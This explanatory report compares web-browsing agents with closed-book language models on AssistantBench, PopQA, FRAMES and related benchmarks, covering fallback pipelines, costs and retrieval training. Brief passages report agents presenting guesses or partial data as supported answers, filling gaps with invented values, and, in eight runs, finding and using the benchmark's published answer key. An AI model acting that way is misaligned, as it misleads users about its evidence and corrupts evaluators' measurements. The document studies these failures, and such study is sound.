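With GPT-4-Turbo, SPA→CB answered 166 of the 181 tasks. SPA supplied 65 answers and the closed-book model supplied the other 101, which scored 0.253 on average. Whether these extra answers help a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

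If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points, with partial credit counted as a fraction of a right answer, each extra answer gains 0.253 points and loses 0.747c points on average. The two are equal when c is 0.253/0.747, or about 0.34. If a wrong answer loses more than about a third of what a right one earns, SPA alone is the better system, even though its accuracy is less than half the pipeline's. With Claude, the break-even penalty is about 0.40.

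Those figures favor the fallback because they give partial credit for near misses. Only 8 of the 101 extra answers matched the reference exactly. If only exact matches were useful, SPA alone would be better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 0.09 of the credit for a right one. The real threshold is between that value and the one calculated with partial credit, since some answers without an exact match are correct in substance. It also depends on the question. An estimate that is 15% too low can still help a buyer who wants a rough idea of prices in Queen Anne, but a plausible guess about a gym class is useless to someone who goes there and finds that the class doesn't exist.

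SPA→CB is better than the closed-book model alone, however heavily wrong answers are penalized. It earns more credit and answers slightly fewer tasks wrongly (66.5% of all tasks, compared with 67.3%).

A pipeline could reduce the harm by telling the user which system produced each answer. On these results, the label would be of limited help, because SPA's answers averaged 0.309 and the closed-book model's 0.253, so a user would have good reason to check both.

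### Memory first, then search

The pipelines above run the browsing agent on every task, at about $2 each, before trying a closed-book model that costs less than a cent. Running the closed-book model first, and the agent only when that model abstains, would save most of the browsing cost.

Yoran and colleagues didn't test running the closed-book model first and passing its unanswered tasks to SPA, but their answer rates allow a rough estimate of the result. With GPT-4-Turbo, the one-shot closed-book model answered 162 test tasks, leaving 19 for SPA, which answered four of them. If those four answers were as good as SPA's average, accuracy would rise from 22.2% to about 22.9%. If all four were perfect, it would reach 24.4%, still below SPA→CB's 25.2%. The average cost would fall to about $0.22 per task.

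Claude abstained more often as a closed-book model, so the agent would run on more tasks, about a quarter of the total. SPA answered 10 of the 43 tasks that Claude left unanswered. At SPA's average precision, those answers would raise accuracy from 21.9% to about 24%, roughly half the gain from the original order.

Trying the closed-book model first therefore uses less compute but loses much of the benefit, because the model answers many questions that it should leave to the agent. The pipeline needs a better signal of when the model's memory is unreliable than whether it answers. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) found that the popularity of a question's subject is a simple signal of this.

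PopQA is a set of about 14,000 questions generated from entries in the database Wikidata, using templates for 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's place of birth. It measures the popularity of each question's subject by monthly Wikipedia page views. Larger models answered more questions about popular subjects correctly but improved little on obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 16% right, and GPT-3 davinci-003, a far larger model, got 19%.

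Mallen and colleagues then gave the models one paragraph from Wikipedia along with each question. They sorted the questions by whether davinci-003 was right with and without the paragraph found by Contriever, a retriever that matches texts by their vectors.

| Result for GPT-3 davinci-003 | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 24% | 83% |
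| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only from memory | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both ways | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and made 10% wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. Most of the new errors came from retrieved paragraphs that didn't contain the answer. A selector that always chose the better of the two methods would have answered 51% of the questions correctly, 10 points more than always retrieving.

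*Adaptive retrieval* is meant to capture some of that difference by using a popularity threshold, chosen on a development set for each kind of fact. The system retrieves a paragraph when popularity is below the threshold, and otherwise the model answers from memory. The system makes this decision before the model answers, so it doesn't depend on the model responding that it can't answer.

The best version reached 46.5% accuracy on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best system that treated every question the same way. In that version, the model wrote its own background passage before answering the popular questions, so the 46.5% isn't directly comparable with the 51% ceiling for plain memory and Contriever. The method also cut GPT-3's usage costs by about half, because the model read fewer retrieved paragraphs. On EntityQuestions, a dataset with mostly obscure subjects, it cut costs by 15% without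 losing accuracy. Models below 10 billion parameters gained little, because they could answer so few questions from memory that the system almost always had to retrieve.

The gain in accuracy over always retrieving is the share of questions the system answers from memory, multiplied by the memory score minus the retrieval score on those questions. A threshold that sends too many questions to memory can therefore reduce accuracy even as it saves money.

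Popularity would be a poor guide for many AssistantBench tasks. Daniel Craig's fame doesn't help a model remember which of his films are on Netflix this month, and the cheapest house sold in Queen Anne in a particular month is obscure even if the area is well known. PopQA's questions, by contrast, ask for a single stable fact about a named subject. Mallen and colleagues warn that their results come from template-generated questions and may not carry over to facts that people naturally ask about.

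### Searching too much and too little

Agents that decide for themselves when to search can make two kinds of error similar to those in PopQA. They search too much if a search leads them away from a correct answer they already had, and too little if they rely on a memory that a search would have corrected. Both errors lower accuracy, but only searching too much also wastes money.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the correct answer from a searchable collection and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Searching this collection lowered the average pass@4 of six models to 6.2%, from 26.1% when they answered from memory. The agents could have kept much of the higher score by recognizing that their searches were failing and falling back on their answers from memory.

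This is a harsher test than ordinary web search, because no query could succeed and some of the remaining documents looked relevant. The closed-book prompt also encourages guessing more than the default search prompt does, so some of the drop may come from the model guessing less often. The result still shows that a model can score lower with a search tool than it does closed-book.

Searching too little hurts accuracy most on questions about recent facts. Every model scored below 2% from memory on the benchmark's questions, so a rule that skipped the search would lose almost every question that searching could have solved. A good rule would have to detect when a question depends on recent events, even when its subject is familiar.

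### What a fallback would do with current models

A fallback helps only if the first system sometimes abstains, and recent agents may rarely do so. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that writes down a condition before each action and then checks whether the result meets it. With GPT-4o, the agent reached 31.8% accuracy and 32.0% precision on AssistantBench, which implies that it answered about 99% of the tasks. A closed-book fallback could therefore have added at most about half a percentage point to its accuracy. The paper's baselines include SPA→CB and two of the other 2024 pipelines, so the agent is compared partly with answers that GPT-4-Turbo gave from memory.

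If the agent does abstain, the result depends on how readily the closed-book model guesses. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with a "hallucination rate", which the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* scores separately from accuracy. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The test's current version has 3,000 open-answer questions.

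These rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the test and had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. The firm's October 2026 article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

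Suppose an agent abstains on 40 of 100 questions, and two closed-book models each know the answers to 8 of the 40. The first model has a hallucination rate of 59%, so it adds 8 right answers and about 19 wrong ones. The second has a rate of 4%, so it adds 8 right answers and about one wrong one. Both pipelines have the same accuracy, but the first fallback does more harm than good if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 times the credit for a right one. For the second, that threshold is about six times the credit.

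Guessing also matters if the closed-book model goes first. More than half of the questions that the 59% model can't answer correctly would never reach the agent, whereas the 4% model would pass on nearly all of the questions it can't answer correctly. A model that rarely guesses is therefore useful in either position, provided it can answer enough questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model would be a useful fallback. In a snapshot from before GPT-6.2's release, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get such a rate by abstaining on almost everything, but it would then add almost nothing as a fallback. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the same snapshot, at 67%. On the test's combined score, which penalizes wrong answers, it got 43, just behind GPT-6 Astra at 44.

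These rates can't transfer directly to a web-agent benchmark. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions, whereas many AssistantBench tasks require several facts and a calculation. The prompt also changes how often a model guesses, as the Beckham example did on AssistantBench. Anyone building a fallback would need to measure how often it guesses, using the actual prompt and the questions the agent leaves unanswered.

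### Forced answers at the step limit

Many recent agents have a kind of fallback built in. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the prompt that ends a run at the step limit, or at 256,000 tokens of text, tells the agent to answer from everything it has gathered so far. The same model answers, and it still has its search results and notes. In the example of the three gyms, it could at least name the gyms it had found, or pick the one most likely to open early. AssistantBench's fallback model would have only the question. (Cai and colleagues' HyWe also keeps a shared history, but it does so while switching between ways of browsing.)

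Forced answers are much less reliable than answers an agent reaches on its own. Jeong and colleagues measured this on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a similar set of questions with longer chains of facts. When the agent's own checks confirmed that it had reached the goal, the final answer was correct 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. When the run ended in a forced answer, the figures were 41% and 19%. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since an agent is more likely to run out of attempts when a question is hard or the search engine finds nothing useful.

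Under accuracy scoring, a forced answer that is right 19% of the time still scores better on average than an abstention. If wrong answers are penalized, forcing an answer on MuSiQue raises the expected score only when the penalty is less than about 0.23 of the credit for a right answer. On HotpotQA, the limit is about 0.69. The agent could also use its failed checks to mark the answer as uncertain. This would be more informative on these two datasets than on AssistantBench, because their confirmed answers are two to three times as likely to be right as the forced ones.

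Keeping the evidence may not always help. If an agent has found part of the answer, its notes should give it an advantage over a closed-book model. But if it has collected 250 steps of irrelevant results, they may lead it to reject a correct answer it remembered, as the test with the supporting documents removed suggests. To compare the two methods, researchers would have to give the questions from runs that hit the limit to the same model without the search history. The difference between the two scores on those questions, multiplied by the share of runs that hit the limit, would be the overall accuracy gained or lost by keeping the evidence.

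Jeong and colleagues also found that, on AssistantBench tasks that ask about several places or items, their agent did better when it passed on partial findings marked as uncertain. When its checks required a complete result during a run, it tended to fill the gaps with plausible values it had no evidence for. Their AssistantBench agent therefore doesn't retry a failing step indefinitely, but calls GPT-4o with web search for new evidence after two rejections in a row. Its first fallback is another search rather than the model's memory.

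## AssistantBench run again with newer agents

The 2024 scores came from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the 33 development tasks. Its leaderboard, HAL, now lists 15 configurations, each a model at a given level of reasoning effort. All of them use Browser-Use, a Python program that lets a language model operate a web browser.

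Browser-Use works much like SPA, updating its notes and setting a new goal at every step. However, HAL stops it after 20 steps, while SPA was allowed 30.

### Fifteen configurations in one browser agent

The accuracy and total cost below come from HAL's AssistantBench page, and the last column divides the cost by 33.

| Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 38.8% | $15.15 | $0.46 |
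| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 35.2% | $41.69 | $1.26 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 28.1% | $9.22 | $0.28 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 23.8% | $16.39 | $0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4% | $14.15 | $0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.7% | $56.00 | $1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high effort) | 13.8% | $779.72 | $23.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high effort) | 13.1% | $16.13 | $0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (high effort) | 11.8% | $99.23 | $3.01 |
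| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.8% | $18.18 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.3% | $385.43 | $11.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | $75.60 | $2.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.6% | $2.18 | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.0% | $12.66 | $0.38 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.0% | $5.30 | $0.16 |

On the same 33 tasks in 2024, Yoran and colleagues measured 23.7% for the one-shot closed-book GPT-4-Turbo, 12.7% for SPA and 29.3% for the hybrid, SPA→CB. Only o3 and GPT-5 beat the hybrid. Eleven of the 15 newer configurations scored below the 2024 closed-book model, and seven scored below SPA.

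The best of the new agents is still a large improvement on the old ones. Browser-Use with o3 was three times as accurate as SPA and cost about a quarter of SPA's $2 per task. Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort cost about 50 times as much as o3 and was about a third as accurate. Its price per token was only seven to nine times o3's, so it must have processed several times as much text. HAL's cost figures leave out the discount providers give for text a model has already processed. An agent sends much of the same history at every step, so the real bills may have been lower.

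Small differences in this table mean little. HAL ran each configuration only once, and if each task is counted as right or wrong, o3's score has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way. Its lead over SPA→CB equals about three tasks, and its lead over GPT-5 about one. HAL ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort. The higher level raised the score for two of them and lowered it for the other two, which could easily be chance.

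The web had also changed since 2024, so the answers to some tasks may have changed too. If a gym has moved its first class from 6:30 to 7:30, an agent that reads the current timetable correctly gets no credit, while a model trained on the old timetable may match the reference answer. Running an old benchmark on live websites can therefore favor models that answer from training data over agents that browse.

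### Why some strong models scored so low

Kapoor and colleagues examined the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model, here GPT-5, to find behavior that researchers describe. Of the runs that scored zero, 56% ended in a way that suggested that the browser or the agent program had crashed, compared with only 2% of the runs that earned any credit. The 56% relies on GPT-5's reading of the logs, because the researchers' hand checks covered other kinds of behavior. Some of the crashed runs would probably have failed anyway. Even so, much of what HAL counts as failure may have little to do with how well the model searches.

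AssistantBench's instruction not to guess also lowered accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but returned nothing because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient, though a user might welcome that caution.

Browser-Use and AssistantBench also have different rules for abstaining. In AssistantBench, the agent should leave the answer blank, while Browser-Use has the model write an answer and mark the task as unsuccessful. One task asks for the smallest house with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms that sold on Prince Edward Island between June 2022 and May 2024. A Claude Opus agent couldn't get past Zillow's bot detection to see the records. On its last step it marked the task as unsuccessful and explained why it had no reliable answer, and the scorer treated the explanation as an answer. Kapoor and colleagues write that such cases lowered both accuracy and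 precision. But a blank answer already scores zero, so compared with a proper abstention, these cases can lower precision but not accuracy.

Other agents did guess, and some gained from it. When a review site blocked o4-mini, the agent gave a figure from what it called "external knowledge" without retrieving anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed ten years of snowfall data but found only some of the years, and it presented the result as an estimate for the whole period.

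Docent's results suggest that unsupported answers were common even among the successes. Excluding abstentions, it flagged 45% of answers scoring at least 0.75, and 67% of lower-scoring answers, for missing some of the evidence they needed. For example, an agent might find the closest bar but never check that it has wheelchair access. When the researchers checked 49 flagged runs by hand, they agreed with 87% of the flags. The 45% means that a good score in Browser-Use often came without the browsing the task was supposed to require, but it isn't a measure of memory alone, because an answer without full evidence may come from memory, from a guess based on part of the evidence, or from both.

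In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's own answers on Hugging Face or in a research paper. One task asks for the closest place to eat near Harkness Memorial State Park in Connecticut that is still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the dataset, which gives the answer as McDonald's, and noted that it appeared to be a test for AI systems. It then searched for McDonald's near the park to confirm the answer. GPT-4.1 found an answer in a paper's summary but didn't use it and returned a blank answer. The eight cases are about 2% of the runs (12 configurations on 33 tasks), too few to explain the ranking.

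### The closed-book score that is missing

HAL has no closed-book score for any of its 15 configurations, so the published results don't show how much the browser adds. For o3, it would be adding about 4 points if the model could score 35% from memory, and about 24 if it could score only 15%.

The nearest comparison is the March 2025 rerun by Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests. Its version of AssistantBench leaves out all the fallback pipelines, as well as SeeAct and SPA, which would need too much extra code. It replaces them with a simpler agent that has web search and a browser. The table gives the full results on the 33 development tasks.

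| System | GPT-4-Turbo accuracy | GPT-4-Turbo answer rate | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, zero-shot | 26.5% | 84.8% | 30.1% | 87.9% |
| Closed-book, one-shot | 32.4% | 91.6% | 31.1% | 87.9% |
| Retrieval, zero-shot | 15.7% | 54.6% | 6.9% | 30.3% |
| Retrieval, one-shot | 14.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| Browser and search | 13.8% | 69.7% | 20.1% | 93.9% |

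GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 31.1% closed-book, higher than 13 of HAL's 15 browsing configurations. A closed-book run of all 33 tasks cost about $0.20. HAL marks o3 and o4-mini at low effort as the configurations with the best accuracy for their cost. Adding closed-book GPT-4o to HAL's chart would remove o4-mini from that group, because o4-mini was less accurate and far more expensive. o3 would remain, but it costs about 75 times as much as closed-book GPT-4o for a gain equal to two and a half tasks.

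With the Inspect prompts, one-shot GPT-4-Turbo also scored higher closed-book than in the original study, by almost three tasks. A comparison with the 2024 closed-book score may therefore overstate the newer agents' advantage. The Inspect Evals page doesn't show how large the change is, because it compares its scores with the original paper's results on the 181 test tasks.

In the original study, the browsing agents did worse than the closed-book model largely because they often gave up. That can't explain the GPT-4o result here, because with a browser and search it answered 31 of the 33 tasks, two more than it did from memory. Its precision still fell from about 35% to 21%. GPT-4-Turbo tended to use the browser more and got stuck in loops, so its run cost about $50, compared with $4 for GPT-4o.

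One-shot retrieval with GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. It answered only 13 tasks, but its average score on them was 56%, the highest precision in the table. A pipeline that falls back to the closed-book model on the other 20 tasks might therefore work well. If the closed-book model scores its usual 31% on the 13 tasks that retrieval answered, the pipeline would reach about 41%, above o3 in Browser-Use. If those 13 tasks are easier and it scores 50% on them, the pipeline would reach only about 34%. The maintainers list such pipelines as possible future work.

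With the Inspect version, anyone can run the same questions, prompts and scoring on a new model with a single command. The closed-book results should be fairly easy to reproduce, and the published scores are averages of three runs. The retrieval and browser results came from single runs and depend on what the web returns on the day of the run. Nobody can use this version to check the original SPA or SPA→CB scores.

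Neither HAL nor Inspect Evals reports a closed-book score for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Such a score would be easy to get but hard to interpret, because the answers to the 33 development tasks are public and a newer model may have seen them in training. The answers to the 181 test tasks are hidden, so those tasks are better for measuring what a model can answer from memory.

### Newer systems on the test tasks

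Several teams have submitted systems to be scored on the 181 test tasks. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a group of agents led by an orchestrator, which plans the work and tracks progress. One agent operates a browser, another reads files, a third writes code and a fourth runs it. The standard version uses GPT-4o throughout, and a second version uses OpenAI's o1-preview for the main planning and the coding.

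The agent from Jeong and colleagues, which checks a written condition after each action, has simpler tools. It uses the Serper search service and downloads page text, but it can't run scripts or fill in forms. It breaks each question into up to five steps, such as collecting candidates and filtering them. If its final answer is blank or a refusal, it tries again, and after three weak attempts it submits the best answer it has. Jeong and colleagues also list two other GPT-4o systems, Infogent and ACP.

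| System | Model | Accuracy | Exact match | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infogent | GPT-4o | 14.5% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| SPA→CB | GPT-4-Turbo | 25.2% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| Magentic-One | GPT-4o | 25.3% | 11.0% | 16.9% |
| SPA→CB | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.4% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Magentic-One | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 27.7% | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| ACP | GPT-4o | 28.3% | 11.0% | 15.5% |
| Jeong and colleagues' agent | GPT-4o | 31.8% | 14.9% | 16.0% |

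HAL's 38.8% for o3 doesn't belong in this table because it was measured on the development tasks, which seem somewhat easier. SPA→CB scored 29.3% on them and 25.2% on the test tasks.

*Magentic-One* reports a 95% margin of error of 6.3 points for its GPT-4o score and finds no statistically significant difference between its stronger version and either SPA→CB pipeline. The GPT-4o version's precision equals its accuracy, so it answered every task and left none for a closed-book fallback. It matched SPA→CB without passing any questions to a separate closed-book model, although GPT-4o may have answered some from memory.

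Jeong and colleagues' agent leads the GPT-4o version of Magentic-One by 6.5 points, or about 12 tasks' worth of credit. The entire lead comes from the easy and medium tasks, on which at least one 2024 model had scored well from memory. On the hard tasks, the agent is slightly behind. Better checking of search results or GPT-4o's memory may explain the gain, but there is no closed-book GPT-4o score on the test tasks to separate the two.

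Jeong and colleagues attribute their agent's lower score on the hard tasks to its lack of a browser. The gap is only 0.9 points, or one task out of 116, so it is weak evidence of the value of operating a browser.

Exact matches show less progress. Jeong and colleagues' agent matched the reference on 27 of the 181 tasks in 2026, compared with 25 for SPA→CB with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

### Current models

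None of these scores come from today's leading models. Princeton University has paused adding new models to HAL so it can work on measuring agents' reliability. The company behind Browser-Use tests current models, but on its own set of 180 tasks on live websites. In Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), updated in October, GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort leads with 81.3 points out of 100, at $1.92 per task. The company's own fast model scored 72.9 at $0.11 per task.

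Those scores suggest that browsing agents have become far more capable than the ones HAL ran in 2025, but they can't replace AssistantBench results. The tasks are different, and a judge awards points against a weighted list of requirements instead of comparing a short answer with a reference. The company also ran its own model in Browser-Use and the other companies' models in a different program, so the gap between 72.9 and 81.3 reflects differences in both the models and the software used to run them.

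## FRAMES: no retrieval, one retrieval step and several on the same questions

Unlike AssistantBench, FRAMES can be used to compare one search with several. It has 824 questions that can be answered from Wikipedia articles. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the same questions with no search, one search, up to 25 searches, or all the articles needed to answer them. They posted the study in September 2024, and it appeared at NAACL, a language-processing conference, in April 2025.

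### Questions that need several articles

The researchers first had a language model write the questions. More than 30% of its output contained invented questions or answers, and the model struggled to write questions that needed more than four articles. The researchers then gave human writers a version of the same instructions. About 36% of the finished questions need two Wikipedia articles, 35% need three, 16% need four, and the rest need up to 15.

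One FRAMES question asks for the name of the questioner's future wife. She has the same first name as the mother of the 15th first lady of the United States, and her surname is the maiden name of the second assassinated president's mother. James Buchanan, the 15th president, never married, so his niece Harriet Lane acted as first lady. Her mother was named Jane. The second assassinated president was James Garfield, whose mother was born Eliza Ballou, so the answer is Jane Ballou. EvalScope's *FRAMES*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists the five articles that go with the question.

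Krishna and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions to make the answers hard to guess, and added dates where an answer could change. Annotators rechecked the questions three months after they were collected, and the 5.5% whose answers no longer held were removed. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched human ones 96% of the time. Unlike AssistantBench, FRAMES gives no credit for a near miss.

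### What one search finds

The study's search engine uses BM25, a formula that ranks articles by how often they contain the query's words, giving more weight to rare words. In the one-search setting, the query is the whole question, and the model receives the top two or four articles. In the oracle setting, the model receives every article that the question's writer used.

| Setting | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
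|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 40.8% | 26.3% |
| One search, two articles | 45.2% | 28.8% |
| One search, four articles | 47.4% | 31.5% |
| Five rounds of searching, no planning instructions | about 52% | not reported |
| Five rounds of searching, with planning instructions | 66% | not reported |
| All the correct articles | 72.9% | 66.5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 54 more questions correctly with one search that returned four articles than it did from memory. That is a fifth of what the correct articles would have added. The search engine limited the gain, because its top four results included on average 15% of the articles a question needed. Most of the correct answers with search must still have depended heavily on memory.

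The future-wife question shows why. It contains "president", "mother" and "wife", which appear in thousands of biographies, but not Buchanan, Lane, Garfield or Ballou. A person wouldn't know to look up Harriet Lane until they had found out who lived in the White House with Buchanan, and a search engine given only the original question lacks that information too. Returning four articles instead of two raised the share of needed articles retrieved only from 12% to 15%. Some FRAMES questions are easier to search for, such as one that asks for an airport near the intersection of US-52 and I-95 and so names both roads.

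Even when given all the correct articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 27% of the questions wrong. About 80% of those errors were on questions that involve arithmetic, reading a table, or a final step such as converting a year into Roman numerals. Providing the articles also narrowed the gap between the two Gemini models from 14.5 points to 6.4, which suggests that much of the larger model's lead without retrieval came from its greater factual knowledge.

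Krishna and colleagues treat the no-retrieval and oracle scores as lower and upper bounds, though scores can fall outside them. Irrelevant search results can push a score below the no-retrieval one, as they probably did on AssistantBench. On numerical questions, the multi-step system did better than the oracle, which answers in a single call and so may have missed figures in long articles. EvalScope's version of FRAMES also puts the articles in the prompt, which averages about 68,000 characters. Its scores therefore measure reading and reasoning, and aren't comparable with those of systems that had to search.

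### Searching in rounds

The multi-step system has three settings: the number of rounds (n), the number of queries per round (k) and the number of articles fetched per query. It works as follows:

1. Start with a context that contains only the question.
2. Have the model write a search query based on everything in the context.
3. Fetch the articles with the highest BM25 scores for that query.
4. Add any articles that aren't already in the context.
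5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has written k queries in each of n rounds.
6. Have the model answer the question from the accumulated context.

On the future-wife question, a good first round would include one query for the 15th president and another for presidents who died in office. The results name Harriet Lane and James Garfield. In the second round, the model can search for both people and read their mothers' names. Two rounds are enough because the halves of the question are independent. A model that remembers that Buchanan was the 15th president could skip a query, so memory helps with searching as well as answering.

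The published pseudocode has the model write the queries one at a time. But Krishna and colleagues count only six consecutive model calls for five rounds and an answer, which implies that the model writes all five of a round's queries in one call.

With five rounds, five queries per round and two articles per query, accuracy rose from about 45% to about 52%, a modest gain for 25 queries. The queries were too similar, and a model that started in the wrong direction never corrected itself. Adding a few examples of good query sequences to the prompt, along with instructions not to repeat queries and to think step by step, raised the best score to 66%. That closes more than three quarters of the gap between the closed-book and oracle scores.

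The instructions may not account for all of the last 14 points. The 52% run fetched two articles per query and the 66% run fetched ten, which raised the maximum number of articles in the context from 50 to 250. A single search never supplied more than four articles, so comparing it with the multi-step runs also mixes the benefit of later queries with the benefit of more text. A single search that returned 250 articles would have helped separate the two, though it probably wouldn't have reached 66%, given how little the move from two articles to four helped.

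### Training a model to search

Krishna and colleagues improved the queries by changing the prompt. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained the model with reinforcement learning, which has a model try a task repeatedly and makes the successful behavior more likely.

For each training question, the model writes out its reasoning and can then write a search query between two markers. The program stops the model there, runs the search and pastes in the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model then carries on, with a limit of four actions. The reward is the exact-match score of the final answer. Nobody shows the model what a good query looks like. Training maximizes

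E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for response y to question x, and the second term penalizes the model π for drifting too far from the original, π_ref. Much of the response is text that the search engine returned. Jin and colleagues exclude that text from the training signal, so that the model learns only from words it wrote. Without this exclusion, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter model was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

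One example question is where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. Search-R1 searched for the fragrance, found Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then ran an unnecessary third search on McComb. A model trained the same way but without search named Beyoncé and answered Houston.

The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Jin and colleagues tested the models on those two datasets and five others: TriviaQA, PopQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. Questions in the last two also require chaining facts together. The table gives exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 models. The first three columns are for the 7-billion-parameter version, and the averages cover all seven datasets. IRCoT and Search-o1 are prompting methods similar to ReAct.

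| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average, 3B | Average, 7B | Average, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 13.4% | 18.3% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 18.1% | 22.7% |
| One search | 34.9% | 29.9% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| IRCoT | 22.4% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 18.1% | 23.9% | 22.1% |
| Search-o1 | 15.1% | 18.7% | 5.8% | 25.5% | 20.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained without search | 29.7% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 22.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
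| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 43.1% | 47.9% |

The last two rows are for models that started from Qwen's base version. Search-R1 averaged 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.3% when it started from the version tuned to follow instructions.

For the two smaller models, prompting for repeated searches worked worse than searching once. At 14 billion parameters, one of the prompted methods, Search-o1, beat the single search. These models seem to have had the same problem as Gemini before the planning instructions, but more severely. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, even a single search lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score, from 25.3% to 16.0%.

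Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 improves on retrieval baselines by 41% with the 7-billion-parameter model. This is a relative gain, from 30.4% to 43.1%, and the one-search model in the comparison was not trained on the task. Training alone makes a large difference here, since at 14 billion parameters the model trained without search beat the untrained model with one search. The table has no model trained to use a single search, so it can't isolate the value of additional searches.

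Search-R1 leads a single search by 13.1 points on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, and by almost the same amount on HotpotQA. Extra searches probably don't explain the lead on Natural Questions, but the model had trained on both datasets and may have learned their answer style. On the five datasets it hadn't trained on, its lead averages 5.9 points for the two that mostly ask for single facts and 17.0 points for the three that chain facts. This is the expected pattern if later searches help with questions like the one about the fragrance.

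Search-R1 averaged 37.5% when it trained with one passage per search, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five, so more text per search wasn't always better. Every method in the study used the same search engine. BrowseComp-Plus later ran Search-R1 with different search engines over a fixed collection.

### FRAMES scores since 2024

Newer models have surpassed Gemini 1.5 Pro's 66%. In Moonshot AI's own comparison of models with tools, its Kimi K2 Thinking scored 87.0% and GPT-5 scored 86.0%. Both scores are also well above the 72.9% that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached when given every correct article, so that ceiling was due more to the 2024 model's reasoning than to the difficulty of the questions.

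Small models have improved too. In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 824 questions using Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The agent could search up to eight times, received three passages per search and scored 59.2%. That is within seven points of the best 2024 result, which came from a much larger model that was given far more text.

Scores without search have also risen. The clearest recent comparison is Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on FRAMES n=50 (full)*, a results page from December 2025. GPT-4o scored 38.2% without web search and 63.5% with it, a gain of 25 points, which is almost exactly what Gemini 1.5 Pro gained from multi-step retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.3% without search. The "n=50" in the title suggests a sample of only 50 questions, which would give each score a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but the rise from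 Gemini 1.5 Pro's 40.8% to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.3% is still likely to be real.

Some of that rise may have little to do with better reasoning. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data. Krishna and colleagues tried to limit this problem by requiring calculations on top of the facts, but they acknowledge that training data could still inflate scores. The FRAMES questions and answers have also been public since 2024, and a model that saw "Jane Ballou" next to the question in training could give the answer without working it out.

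These results show that search still helps on FRAMES, but none includes a one-search score for a recent model, so they don't show whether the gap between one search and several has held. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) comes closest, though only with older, small models. It scores answers by the words they share with the reference, so its figures are far lower than a judge's would be. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, step-by-step reasoning without search scored 17.6% on FRAMES, two simple retrieval methods about 12%, IRCoT 6.8% and Search-R1 18.0%. So even Search-R1, which is trained to search, hardly beat memory at this model size. Its 0.4-point lead is also weak evidence, because its seven scores in that table don't match its printed average.

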